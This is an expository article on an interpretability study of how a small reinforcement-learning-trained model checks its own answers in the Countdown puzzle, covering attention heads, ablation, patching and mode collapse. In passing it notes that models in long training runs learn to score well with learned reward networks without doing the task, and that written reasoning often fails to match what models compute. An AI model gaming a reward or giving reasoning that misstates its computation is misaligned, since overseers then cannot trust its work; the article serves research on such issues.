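# How Small Language Models Trained by Reinforcement Learning Check Their Own Answers in Arithmetic Search

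## The puzzle, the training method and the parts of a transformer

Self-verification is a language model's judgement of its own answer partway through its reasoning text. Models that learn to solve problems by reinforcement learning do it often. On an arithmetic puzzle with a target of 28, for example, the model tries a calculation, writes the result, and adds either "(this works)" or "(not 28)". In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a three-billion-parameter model on one such puzzle, Countdown, and then searched its internals for the parts that determine which phrase it writes.

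### Countdown

In Countdown, a player gets three or four numbers and must combine them with +, -, * and / to reach a target, using each number once. For example, if the numbers are 20, 14 and 40 and the target is 28, one solution is 40 * 14 / 20. *LLM-First Search* (2025) describes the puzzle as a generalisation of the Game of 24, and uses a looser version in which players may leave numbers out.

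Lee and colleagues print their model's attempt at this example. The model tries 40 - 14 - 20, then three more combinations of plus and minus, and marks all four "(not 28)". Then it writes 40 * 14 / 20 = 560 / 20 = 28 and marks that "(this works)". It miscalculates 40 - 14 - 20 as -10 instead of 6, but the "(not 28)" label is still correct because neither number is 28.

Countdown suits this question for three reasons. First, the prompt gives the target at a known position. If the verdict depends on a comparison with the target, some part of the network has to carry that number to the position where the model gives its verdict. Lee and colleagues chose Countdown because this gave them a guess about where to look. Second, correctness is exact, so every attempt can be labelled without human judgement. Third, a solution usually takes many attempts. Three numbers allow six orders, sixteen choices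 of two operations and two ways of bracketing, which makes 192 written expressions; four numbers allow 7,680. Many of these have the same value, but a solver that doesn't guess well still writes down many failed attempts, which provide more verdicts to study.

Checking a Countdown answer is also far easier than finding one, as *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) notes in using the puzzle as a controlled toy task. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025) uses Countdown because it requires planning and search, but its search space is small enough to analyse.

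Unlike Countdown, most problems do not include the answer in the question. Lee and colleagues call checking in Countdown context-based verification and distinguish it from prior-based verification, where a model would have to judge an answer from general knowledge.

### Reasoning text and a checked reward

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a digit, and each new token depends on all the text before it. Chain-of-thought text is the working that a model writes before its final answer. It helps because each intermediate result becomes input for what follows. After writing 560 / 20, for example, the model can use those numbers in later steps. Chain-of-thought text also helps researchers study verification, because the verdict appears at an identifiable token, just after an opening bracket, and they can inspect the network at that point.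 However, the text is poor evidence about the computation behind it. Lee and colleagues cite a growing body of work in which written reasoning fails to match what the model computes, and they give this as a reason to examine the model's internals. Verdict words can also disappear during training. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, a model of the same family at first wrote remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high", but later in training it tried one combination after another until it hit the target, with no words of evaluation.

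Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own output instead of on text to imitate. *ReSyn* (2026) describes the process for problems with checkable answers. In each round, the trainer draws a question, the model writes several answers, and a program scores each answer 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. The trainer then updates the model's parameters to make the correct answers more likely and the others less likely. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for this method. Earlier practice scored answers with a second neural network trained on human preferences, which this method replaces with a checking function. For Countdown, that function takes only a few lines of code, which confirm that the final expression uses the right numbers and equals the target.

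The Chinese company DeepSeek made the recipe famous with *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For reasoning problems, it gave equal weight to a reward for a correct final answer and a reward for format, which the model earned by enclosing its reasoning in a pair of tags. DeepSeek avoided a learned reward network for these problems because models in long training runs find ways to score well with it without doing the task. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and each answer's effect on the update depended on its advantage, which was its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 are correct, and format is ignored, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so a correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and a wrong one about -0.58. If all 16 are correct, every advantage is zero, so the rewards for that question don't change the model.

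Lee and colleagues used the same two rewards, neither of which depends on the verdicts a model writes as it works. A model could write "(this works)" after a wrong sum without losing any reward, as long as its final answer was right. If training shapes the check, it does so indirectly, because a model that recognises a solution can stop and submit it.

### What counts as small

"Small" here mostly means pretrained models with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Lee and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-3B. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* compared that model with Llama-3.2-3B, and *Escaping the Verifier* ran its Countdown experiments at 1.5 billion parameters. Before any reinforcement learning, these models had been trained on a great deal of text, including arithmetic and words such as "correct" and "failed". Checking that appears after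 reinforcement learning may therefore have begun in pretraining. Other authors use "small" for much smaller models. In *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning*, Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025) built tiny transformers that verify their own steps without any natural language.

Earlier studies of small transformers trained from scratch traced how the models find paths. *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (Spies, Edwards and colleagues, 2024) examined how models of about 19 million parameters represent the connections in a maze. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) recovered an algorithm in which each layer enlarges, for every point of a graph, the set of points the model has found to be reachable from it. Neither study traced how a model checks a candidate it has just proposed.

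### Hidden states and attention heads

A transformer, the architecture behind all these models, processes text through a stack of layers. At every layer it holds one vector for each token, a list of some two thousand numbers in a model of this size. That vector is the token's hidden state. Layers add to it and never replace it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the step from one layer to the next, leaving out some rescaling, as

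new state = old state + attention output + MLP output

so the state at any depth is the token's starting vector plus everything that every earlier component has written. This is why it makes sense to ask what a single component contributed. After the last layer, an output layer compares the state with a vector for each token in the vocabulary and produces a score for each, the logit. Higher logits mean higher probabilities.

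Attention heads move information between tokens. Each layer has several heads running in parallel, and the label L17H14 means head 14 in layer 17. A head does two separable things. First, it determines which tokens to read from by computing a query vector from the current token and a key vector from each token it can read. The dot product of the query with each key gives a score, and the head turns these scores into weights that sum to 1. For example, if the current token is the bracket before a verdict and three tokens score 2, 0 and 0, their weights are about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11, so the head reads mostly from the token that scored 2. If that token is the "28" in the prompt, the head attends to the target.

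A second pair of weight matrices, for values and outputs, determines what information the head copies from the token and in what form it adds that information to the current hidden state. Two heads can both put most of their attention weight on the "28" and add different information, such as the number's size in one case and its position in the prompt in the other. A plot of attention weights therefore shows which tokens a head reads from, but not what it adds to the hidden state.

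### The gated MLP layer

After attention comes the multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which works on each token separately and cannot fetch anything from elsewhere in the text. Qwen2.5-3B uses a gated version, the gated linear unit (GLU). For a hidden state x, Lee and colleagues give it as

GLU(x) = (σ(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x) W_out

Here W_gate, W_up and W_out are matrices fixed after training, σ is a nonlinear function that the layer applies to each number separately, and ⊙ means multiplying two lists entry by entry. The formula looks opaque until one splits it by neurons. Each neuron j has its own row in all three matrices. The gate row and the up row each take a reading of x, and the product of σ(gate reading) with the up reading is the neuron's activation, m_j. The neuron's row in W_out is a vector, v_j. The whole layer is then a weighted sum:

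GLU(x) = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + m₃v₃ + …

The vectors v_j stay the same for every input, and only the activations change. Lee and colleagues call the v_j GLU output vectors and devote much of their analysis to finding which ones matter.

Take a toy layer with two neurons and a hidden state x = (1, 2). Qwen2.5-3B uses the SiLU function for σ, which turns z into z / (1 + e^(-z)). Neuron 1 has gate row (2, 0) and up row (1, 1), so its readings are 2 and 3. SiLU(2) is about 1.76, and the activation is 1.76 × 3, or about 5.28. Neuron 2 has gate row (0, -1) and up row (1, 0), with readings of -2 and 1. SiLU(-2) is about -0.24, which is also the activation. Now let the output vectors be v₁ = (1, 0) and v₂ = (-1, 2). The layer adds

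5.28 × (1, 0) - 0.24 × (-1, 2) ≈ (5.52, -0.48)

to the hidden state. Neuron 1 does nearly all the work. Neuron 2 is as good as off, yet it still adds a little of its vector *in reverse*, because SiLU lets inactive neurons dip below zero. An older function, ReLU, would have set it to exactly zero. If v₂ happened to push towards the word "failed", then a neuron 2 at rest would push slightly away from it.

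### Reading the network and interfering with it

Two of the standard methods only read hidden states. The logit lens feeds the state at a middle layer directly to the output layer, skipping the layers in between. This produces a ranked list of the words that the state already favours. If "success" ranks high ten layers before the end, the network has something like a verdict by then. The list doesn't show whether later layers use that content, and it misses anything the state holds in a form that doesn't line up with vocabulary words.

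A linear probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on stored hidden states. For Countdown, the states come from the tokens just before a verdict, each state is labelled correct or incorrect, and the probe learns one direction in the vector space for each label. High accuracy means that a simple weighted sum can extract the information from the hidden states, but the network may not use the directions the probe found. For example, Spies and colleagues report that researchers in an earlier maze study had trouble changing their models' behaviour through the features their probes had identified. Spies and colleagues suggest a reason based on one of their own models, which represented each maze connection with a combination of two features, one of them generic, so pushing along a single probe direction disturbed both.

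To learn what a component does for the output, researchers have to interfere with it. In ablation, they switch the component off, most simply by setting its output or weights to zero, and see what fails. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that zero is a somewhat arbitrary choice because it has no special meaning inside a network, and consider the component's average value slightly more principled. Ablation can also give the network states unlike any from its training, and it may then fail for reasons unrelated to the component's job. Comparison with a control helps. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) counts a set of components as necessary only to the extent that removing it hurts accuracy more than removing a control set of matched capacity. Even then, ablation removes everything the component carried. If a head brings forward the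 target and also helps keep the text in its usual format, zeroing it damages both.

Activation patching is more selective. Suppose two Countdown prompts differ only in the target, 28 in one and 34 in the other, and both continue with 40 * 14 / 20 = 560 / 20 = 28. The first run should end in "this works" and the second in "not 34". The researcher saves one head's output from the second run, then repeats the first run with the saved output in place of that head's own. If the verdict changes to "not", the head very likely carried information about the target that the verdict depended on, because the prompts were otherwise identical. The result covers only the difference between these two prompts, and prompts like them. The method can't detect a component that matters equally in both runs.

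The choice of measurement matters too. Suppose the logit of "this" exceeds that of "not" by 2, which gives "this" a probability of about 0.88 if those are the only candidates. Removing a component that supplies half of that lead lowers the probability to about 0.73 but doesn't change the printed word. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore prefer to track the difference in logits, especially while still searching for the relevant parts.

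### Necessary, sufficient, and a whole circuit

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) says that patching supports definitive causal claims, whereas the logit lens and probes provide correlations. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) takes a stricter and more convincing view. Even if changing a component shifts the output, the behaviour may not need that component, because another route through the network might work equally well.

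A component is necessary if the behaviour fails without it, and sufficient if restoring it alone brings the behaviour back. Heimersheim and Nanda match each property to a direction of patching. Copying from a faulty run into a good one tests necessity, and copying from a good run into a faulty one tests sufficiency. A component can have one property without the other. For example, recognising a solution plausibly needs both the target and the result of the attempt. Both are necessary, because the verdict fails if either is wrong, but neither is sufficient, because correcting only one doesn't help when both are wrong. If instead two heads each deliver the target and the model needs only one of them, each is sufficient but neither is necessary. A researcher who ablates heads one at a time would see no change and wrongly conclude that neither matters. Real networks contain such backups. Heimersheim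 and Nanda cite a study in which other components made up for about 70 percent of what the removed one had contributed.

Barez and colleagues define a circuit as a set of components, together with the connections between them, that jointly contribute to a behaviour. To test whether a circuit is sufficient, a researcher replaces the activations of everything outside it with reference values and measures how much of the behaviour remains. To test whether it is necessary, the researcher ablates the circuit and measures the share of performance lost. If a model recognises 100 correct answers out of 100 before the ablation and only 5 after it, the circuit scores 0.95 on necessity. This score doesn't show what those components could do on their own. Barez and colleagues also ask for specificity, meaning that the intervention should affect the behaviour in question more than it affects others.

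Lee and colleagues mostly used ablation on their Countdown model, so they claim only to have found a necessary component of what may be a larger verification circuit.

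## The model trained on Countdown and the test used on its parts

### The training run

The base model, Qwen2.5-3B, has 36 layers with 16 attention heads each, 576 in all. Lee and colleagues trained it on Countdown with *TinyZero*, code that Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) wrote to reproduce DeepSeek-R1-Zero on a small scale. R1-Zero is the version of DeepSeek's recipe that applies reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model, without first training it to imitate worked examples. The prompt gives the numbers and the target, and asks for the working inside one pair of tags and the final expression inside another. It doesn't mention verdicts, so the model writes the phrases "(this works)" and "(not 28)" without being prompted to.

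Lee and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO) to update the model based on its rewards for correctness and format. PPO trains two networks. The actor is the language model itself, and the critic estimates, from the text so far, how much reward the answer will receive. If the critic estimates 0.3 and the answer receives 1, the advantage is +0.7, and the update makes that answer's tokens more likely. If the answer receives 0, the advantage is -0.3, and the update makes them less likely. DeepSeek-R1's method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), replaces the critic's estimate with the average reward for a group of answers to the same problem.

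Each training batch held 256 problems, which PPO processed in mini-batches of 128. The learning rate, which scales each update, was 1e-6 for the actor and 1e-5 for the critic. A penalty discouraged the actor from moving its token probabilities far from the base model's. It was based on the KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, with a coefficient of 0.001. Responses could run to 1,024 tokens, enough for about thirty attempts at a three-number puzzle.

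### One trace, and the token where the model decides

Given the numbers 20, 14 and 40 and the target 28, the trained model restates the problem and then writes five attempts. The model's text does not include the true values shown in this table.

| Attempt | Working the model wrote | True value | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 - 14 - 20 | 10 - 20 = -10 | 6 | (not 28) |
| 40 - 14 + 20 | 26 + 20 = 46 | 46 | (not 28) |
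| 40 + 14 - 20 | 54 - 20 = 34 | 34 | (not 28) |
| 40 + 14 + 20 | 54 + 20 = 74 | 74 | (not 28) |
| 40 * 14 / 20 | 560 / 20 = 28 | 28 | (this works) |

After the last line it repeats the solution, closes its reasoning and submits (40 * 14) / 20.

The model keeps to the format even when the search goes badly. Given 30, 90, 27 and 19 and the target 74, it wrote 90 - 30 - 27 + 19 four times in a row, marked it "(not 74)" each time, and never tried 90 + 30 - 27 - 19, which is 74. Given 3, 87 and 38 and the target 46, it began with the solution, 87 - 38 - 3, but miscalculated 87 - 38 as 116 and arrived at 113. It correctly judged that 113 was "(not 46)", and so rejected the right expression.

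This regularity makes the model easy to study. Once the text reaches "= 28 (", the next token is nearly always "this" or "not", so the hidden state at the bracket is the model's state just before it outputs one of two known words. A simple text search finds every such position, and the next word labels it. Lee and colleagues could therefore average over hundreds of verdicts without reading any of them. Free-form remarks would be harder to study this way because it's hard to tell at which token the judgement took place.

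### Why training narrows the output

Lee and colleagues attribute the uniform traces to mode collapse, the tendency of models to lose variety when they train on rewards or preferences. They cite earlier work for this and don't measure it in their own run. Zhou and Li (2026) measure it on Countdown in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* and give a simple account of how it happens.

Suppose the model can begin a solution in several ways. It picks way b with probability q_b and then succeeds with probability μ_b, and μ̄ is its average success over all the ways. If the success rates stay fixed, the training pressure on the model's preference for way b is

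q_b (μ_b - μ̄)

The factor q_b is there because a model trained on its own output learns only from what it writes. Suppose one way succeeds 50 percent of the time and a better way succeeds 90 percent of the time. If the model uses them equally often, μ̄ is 0.7 and the push towards the better way is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. If it uses the better way only once in a hundred tries, μ̄ is 0.504 and the push is 0.01 × 0.396, or about 0.004. The push is 25 times weaker only because the better way is rare. Zhou and Li derived this for the opening steps of a solution, but the algebra isn't specific to openings, so it plausibly holds for ways of wording a verdict too.

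Their main experiment closely follows the one by Lee and colleagues. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with PPO and the TinyZero setup, saved the model every 25 steps up to step 275, and had each saved version answer each of 150 unseen problems 320 times. A solver listed every valid solution to each problem, counting expressions as the same solution if they differ only in the order of adding or multiplying. Coverage is the share of those solutions that the model found at least once.

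| Training step | Single answers correct | Chance of a correct answer in 256 tries | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 0.1% | 22.8% | 9.7% |
| 25 | 0.5% | 41.6% | 18.9% |
| 50 | 5.1% | 59.6% | 33.7% |
| 75 | 12.9% | 54.3% | 28.3% |
| 150 | 32.3% | 45.7% | 15.2% |
| 275 | 28.5% | 38.5% | 11.1% |

The base model's coverage is low mostly because fewer than 3 percent of its outputs have a valid format, so step 50 is a fairer point of comparison. Between steps 50 and 275, accuracy rises more than fivefold and coverage falls by two thirds. Some of that fall comes from 33 problems that the model solved at step 50 but never solved at step 275. But coverage also fell on the 58 problems it solved at both steps, from 56.4 to 28.6 percent.

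Most of the change happens at the start of a solution. Zhou and Li sort solutions into families by their first number and operator. With 4, 5, 7 and 9 and a target of 24, for example, the family "4 *" includes both 4 * 7 + 5 - 9 and 4 * 9 - 7 - 5. They took 1,530 valid solutions written by the solver and compared the probabilities that the models from steps 25 and 275 assigned to them. A typical token before the first operator was about 90 times less probable under the later model than under the earlier one, while a typical token after the operator was only about 1.3 times less probable.

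The later model could still complete many solutions that it no longer started on its own. The model used 28 families of solutions regularly at step 50 but never in 320 samples at step 275. When Zhou and Li supplied the first number and operator, the step-275 model found a valid solution in the family 53 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for the step-50 model. On a wider set of 276 unused families, the step-275 model succeeded only 9 percent of the time.

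In the same data, the share of submitted answers that were correct rose from about one in five at step 50 to nearly all at step 275. At step 50, 24.0 percent of samples contained a readable final answer and 5.1 percent a correct one. At step 275, the figures were 29.0 and 28.5 percent. This may be a sign of checking, since we would expect it from a model that keeps searching until an attempt passes its check, but Zhou and Li didn't examine the model's verdicts on its attempts. They also cut answers off at 256 tokens, a quarter of the training limit, so some failures may be searches that were cut short.

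Their run had no KL penalty, which may have let the model drift further than the one Lee and colleagues studied. A second series of models, trained by someone else with GRPO, also narrowed. Between steps 25 and 450, accuracy rose from 12.1 to 42.9 percent while coverage fell from 46.7 to 26.8 percent. A model can learn the puzzle without this narrowing. When Zhou and Li instead trained the same starting model to imitate several solutions per problem, it reached 33.3 percent accuracy with 70.9 percent coverage.

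In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on Countdown, mostly with GRPO. They sorted solutions into 114 patterns, such as A * B + C, and built a training set with roughly equal numbers of each. When they stopped merging equivalent expressions, they saw that the 1.5-billion-parameter model settled on one of several ways to write the same calculation.

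Park and colleagues also compared PPO with GRPO, using a single PPO run at each model size. PPO reduced the randomness of the output much faster. The 3-billion-parameter model got all 32 of its answers right on 65 percent of problems with PPO and 61 percent with GRPO, but it got at least one right on only 90 percent with PPO, compared with 95 percent with GRPO. The PPO model left out more patterns and used more of the others without error. Lee and colleagues trained with PPO, so a very uniform set of traces is to be expected.

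### What the uniformity costs

Because the model always writes its verdicts in the same two phrases, studying it can't establish whether the parts behind them serve checking in general or only the choice between "this" and "not" after a bracket. The training method also doesn't always produce this format. In experiments by Park and colleagues, small models often first learned to collect the format reward, a tenth of the total, by answering without any working, and some runs never recovered. Their Llama models typically guessed one expression and padded it with repeated answers or gibberish. Runs like these would have given a researcher few verdicts to study.

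The puzzles also cover some kinds of calculation more than others. Park and colleagues drew 10,000 puzzles from the dataset published with TinyZero and found that 18 of their 114 solution patterns solved none of the puzzles. Almost half of the puzzles had only three numbers, and addition and subtraction dominated because the targets are whole numbers from 1 to 99 and random products and quotients rarely fall in that range. A Qwen2.5-3B model trained on that dataset never became reliable on most four-number patterns. If Lee and colleagues used the same data, their evidence about verdicts comes mainly from short chains of addition and subtraction. Zhou and Li's experiments suggest that such a model can carry out calculations it seldom starts, but they don't show how it would judge them.

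### The ablation test

To find out which parts the verdict depends on, Lee and colleagues gathered 300 problems that the intact model had solved correctly and marked as correct. They then had the model generate 100 tokens for each problem. Each time it was about to write a verdict on an attempt, they switched off a chosen set of parts by zeroing the output weights of attention heads and the contributions of GLU neurons. They did this only at the verdicts, not while the model was writing its sums, so a failed verdict can't simply be the result of worse arithmetic.

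The names of the outcomes take some getting used to, because they describe the researchers' success and the model's failure:

- An intervention succeeds if the model writes a correct solution within the 100 tokens and fails to validate it.
- It partly succeeds if the model first marks the solution as wrong but then goes on to say that it has found one. With a target of 62, for instance, the model might reject 68 - 11 + 5 and then give it as the answer anyway.

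If the damaged model rejected 240 of the 300 solutions without correcting itself, rejected 30 but then corrected itself, and accepted 30 at once, the success rate would be 80 percent and the partial success rate 10 percent. The split between full and partial success depends on the length of the window. A hundred tokens hold only three or four attempts, so a run in which the model corrected its mistake soon after the window would still count as a full success.

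As controls, Lee and colleagues switched off randomly chosen heads, 33 in one baseline and three in the other, to match the sizes of the two sets they tested. They averaged each baseline over five draws. The three heads in the small set are all in layer 17, but the random heads can come from any layer, so three random heads from layer 17 would have been a stricter control for that set.

### Only one kind of error counts

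A check can fail by rejecting a correct sum or by accepting a wrong one. The test counts only the first kind of failure. In all 300 problems, the model had found a correct solution, and the score rises when the damaged model writes "not" instead of "this". The damaged model also labels any wrong attempts that come before the solution, but the score doesn't count wrong attempts that it marks "(this works)".

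A high score therefore has several possible explanations. Switching off the heads that Lee and colleagues identified pushes the score close to 100 percent, possibly because the model can no longer compare its result with the target. But a model would score just as well if it had merely become unable to write "this", or if it wrote "not" whenever it lacked information. The second possibility is plausible because a search usually contains several rejections and at most one acceptance, which makes "not" the likelier word by default. Separating these explanations would also require switching off the same heads after wrong sums and counting how many the model accepts. If it accepted some, it would have lost the ability to tell right results from wrong ones, but if it still rejected them all, it might only have lost the ability to accept a result.

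In Countdown, a model that rejects a correct sum can keep searching and may find another solution, or the same one again, but a model that accepts a wrong sum is likely to stop and submit it, losing the accuracy reward. Training therefore penalizes false acceptance more directly, but the ablation test leaves out that error. Lee and colleagues did make their model accept wrong sums by adding a probe's "solution found" direction to its hidden states, but they give only a few example traces and no success rate.

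## Attention heads that look back at the target number

Lee and colleagues guessed that the model checks a result by comparing it with the target in the prompt. If so, some attention heads should attend strongly to the target when the result matches it.

### Selecting the heads

Lee and colleagues looked at where each head put its attention whenever the model wrote a correct result, and they kept every head that put at least 10 percent on the target number in the prompt. This is a high threshold, because a head that spread its attention evenly over 200 tokens would put only 0.5 percent on each.

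Thirty-three of the model's 576 heads passed. One is in layer 31, and the rest are in layer 22 or earlier. The first version of the paper reported 25 heads, and an appendix to the revised version still gives that number. But the smaller sets of heads listed in that appendix contain 29 different heads in total, so 33 is a more credible count than 25.

The rule counts attention only after correct results, so it can select both heads that always attend to the target and heads that attend to it only when the result matches. Either kind could contribute to a check. A head of the first kind only retrieves the target, and a later component has to compare it with the result, while a head of the second kind does the comparison itself.

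The rule also counts only attention to the prompt's copy of the target. In the example with target 28, the model restates the target before its first attempt and repeats it in four "(not 28)" verdicts, so six copies precede the solution. A head that split 48 percent of its attention equally among these copies would give the prompt's copy 8 percent and fail the test. More heads than the 33 listed may therefore attend to the target.

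### A name with another meaning

Lee and colleagues call these heads "previous-token heads", meaning heads that attend to earlier occurrences of the current token. They cite *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* by Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), which instead uses the term for heads that copy information from the token immediately before the current one. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) identifies a head of the latter kind by the diagonal line in its attention plot, which appears because each token attends mainly to the one before it.

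Previous-token heads are best known as the first half of a mechanism that continues repeated text. Suppose a text contains "The cat sat on the mat" and later "The cat" again. The previous-token head records in the hidden state of "sat" that "cat" came just before it. At the second "cat", a head in a later layer, called an induction head, uses this record to find "sat" and make it more likely as the next word.

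The Countdown heads are closer to what Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, call duplicate-token heads. They studied how GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 heads, finishes a sentence that introduces two people and then repeats one of the names. For example, if the sentence says that Mary and John went shopping and John handed a drink to someone, the last word should be "Mary". At the second "John", the duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and pass on its position, which later heads use to avoid repeating that name. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) still uses the usual terms, listing three duplicate-token heads and two previous-token heads in the same model.

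"Target-attending head" is a more accurate name than "duplicate-token head" for the heads Lee and colleagues found in the Countdown model, because their 10 percent rule measures attention to the target and doesn't test whether a head responds to duplication. Olsson and colleagues addressed a similar problem when they defined induction heads by their behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens, which excludes heads that merely attend to plausible next words. A comparable test for Countdown would replace the correct result with a wrong number and measure whether the head's attention to the target falls.

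### One puzzle with 29 heads switched off

The first evidence that these heads matter was informal and came from *The Role of Attention for TinyZero Countdown*, a March 2025 blog post about the same project. In its example, the model must reach 62 using the numbers 11, 5 and 68. The intact model first tries 68 - 11 - 5, miscalculates the result as 47, and marks it "(not 62)". It then writes 68 - 11 + 5 = 57 + 5 = 62 and marks that "(this works)".

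Plots of the model's attention just after it wrote the second result showed several heads attending to earlier copies of 62. The blogger picked 29 heads from these plots, a choice the post calls arbitrary, and stopped them from adding anything to the hidden states. The model still wrote 57 + 5 = 62, but now followed it with "(not 62 - 11 + 5)". It tried and rejected the same expression again. Then it completed five more attempts, with results from 11.18 to 743, and marked each one "(not 62)".

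The damage was narrow. The model could no longer recognise that its own result was the same number as the target, but it still calculated all five of those later attempts correctly, allowing for rounding. It also kept writing the right target after "not", so it could still get the number 62 from somewhere, perhaps through other heads that copied it from an earlier verdict. The phrase "(not 62 - 11 + 5)" is harder to explain. Perhaps the model had rarely met a contradiction like "62 (not 62" in training, and so had no familiar way to continue after writing it.

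This test used a single puzzle and had no control. Its 29 heads also differ from the later selection, as they include two in layer 25, where the 10 percent rule found none. But seven of the 29 are in layer 17, including the three that Lee and colleagues later found to be enough to disable the check.

### The test on 300 problems

Lee and colleagues then ran their ablation test on all 33 target-attending heads, 5.7 percent of the model's total. Without these heads, the model rejected its correct solution in nearly all of the 300 problems and usually kept searching.

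A random control set of the same size contains about two target-attending heads on average (33 × 33 / 576 ≈ 1.9), so it mostly measures the effect of losing other heads. The conclusion that the check depends on the target-attending heads in particular rests on the random sets not having the same effect. The comparison would be stricter if the random heads came from the same layers as the target-attending heads. Of the 33 target-attending heads, 32 are in the first 22 layers, compared with only about 20 of 33 randomly chosen heads. This matters because damage in early layers can affect all the later ones.

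Wang and colleagues found backup heads in GPT-2 small that copied the right name to the output only after the researchers had disabled the heads that normally do it. If the Countdown model had backups outside the 33 heads that could do the whole job, it would have continued to accept its solutions with the 33 disabled. At least one step that the model can't easily replace therefore seems to run through the 33 heads, though the three-head result suggests that many of them don't take part.

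Applying the logit lens to correct attempts shows the failure in more detail. In the intact model, the last layer gave "this" an average probability of 0.98. When Lee and colleagues switched off attention heads, words related to success disappeared from the top of the list, "not" came first, and the model's predictions closely resembled those it makes after a wrong attempt. The model therefore behaved as if it hadn't found a solution, rather than simply breaking down.

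Setting the heads to zero leaves some doubt about why the model rejects its correct solutions. Wang and colleagues got noisy results with this method, perhaps because later components rely on a head's average output as a constant, so they replaced each head's output with its average over sentences of the same form but with unrelated names. In Countdown, researchers could replace each head's output with its average over attempts with many different targets and results. If the model still rejected its correct solutions, missing constants couldn't be the cause. Zeroing random sets of heads only partly addresses this doubt, because those heads may contribute smaller constants at the verdict than the target-attending heads do.

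### Matching a number digit by digit

The model receives a two-digit target as two tokens, one for each digit, although we have so far treated the target as a single thing that a head can attend to, and Lee and colleagues also describe its position as one point in the text. The *Qwen Technical Report* (2023) explains that Qwen's tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, splits numbers into single digits. Qwen2.5 uses the same tokenizer, according to the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024). *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) also reports one token per digit for Qwen2.5, with a separate token for the space before a number. The text "equals 62" therefore ends with three tokens, one each for the space, the 6 and the 2.

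Lee and colleagues don't trace the comparison digit by digit, so any account of it has to be inferred from how attention works elsewhere. The simplest mechanism, a head that attends from the last digit of the result to the same digit earlier in the text, would not be enough to check the answer. It would respond to the target 62 in the same way whether the result was 62, 52 or 72. For a result of 62, it would also match the 2 in the prompt's formatting example, (1 + 2) / 3, and the 2 of 52 in the model's first attempt.

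The model's verdicts suggest that it uses more than one digit, though the evidence here is only two printed examples. In one, the target is 49 and the model correctly rejects 109, which a check of the last digit alone would have accepted. In the other, the target is 68 and it correctly rejects 66, which a check of the first digit alone would have accepted.

A head could match both digits at once if an earlier head, a previous-token head in the usual sense, had added to each digit's hidden state the identity of the digit before it. If the target is 62, the hidden state at its last token would then encode something like "2, preceded by 6", and so would the hidden state at the last token of a result of 62. The later head could then attend to a token that matches on both digits.

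A toy calculation shows how sharply this could separate a match from a near miss. Suppose an earlier token scores 3 if it is the same digit as the current token, and 3 more if the digits before them also match. Attention weights are proportional to e raised to the score. There are 200 tokens to attend to, including the last digit of the target and one stray 2 in the formatting example, and the other 198 score 0.

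- If the result is 62, the target's 2 scores 6 and the stray 2 scores 3. The target's share of the attention is e⁶ / (e⁶ + e³ + 198), or about 65 percent.
- If the result is 52, the target's 2 and the stray 2 both score 3. The target's share is e³ / (2e³ + 198), or about 8 percent.

In this example the head itself compares the numbers, because how much it attends to the target depends on whether they match. A result of 162 also ends in "2, preceded by 6", so to rule it out the head would also have to detect that the 6 in the target comes at the start of the number. The separate space token before each number could mark that boundary.

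Induction heads are another possible route. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* gives the example of the name "Dursley", which its model splits into "D", "urs" and "ley". From a later "D", an induction head should attend to the first "urs", and from a later "urs" to the first "ley". In the puzzle with target 62, from the 6 of the result, such a head would attend to the digits that followed earlier 6s, which are the 8 of 68 and the 2 of 62. From the final 2, it would attend to the full stop that followed 62 in the prompt. The 10 percent rule would probably miss this head, because it would then be attending just past the target. A third possibility is that early layers combine the digits into a representation of the whole number, and the model compares those representations.

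Measuring attention after near misses would help tell these mechanisms apart. If a head attends to the target 62 just as strongly after a result of 52 as after a result of 62, it isn't matching the full number. In smaller models related to the Countdown model, *The Validation Gap* (2025) found "consistency heads" whose attention depends on whether the digits of two results agree, so digit matching is at least plausible here.

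### Detecting a match and passing it on

Wang and colleagues sorted 26 heads in GPT-2 small into seven classes by function. Duplicate-token heads detect the repeated name at its second occurrence, other heads carry that information to the end of the sentence, and "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the output. The researchers tested both where the name movers attend and what they write. When given a name to copy, these heads placed it among the five most likely output words more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head.

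Nobody has sorted the 33 Countdown heads in this way, and the position of the verdict suggests that the heads involved in checking could have different jobs. Lee and colleagues measured attention just after the model had written its result, when the opening bracket comes next. The model chooses between "this" and "not" one token later, at the bracket. If a head detects the match at the last digit of the result, another head may have to carry that information to the bracket. The second head would attend to the result rather than the target, so the 10 percent rule wouldn't select it. Alternatively, a head at the bracket could read the target directly if the bracket's hidden state already contains the result. Patching each head separately at the last digit and at the bracket would show where its contribution matters.

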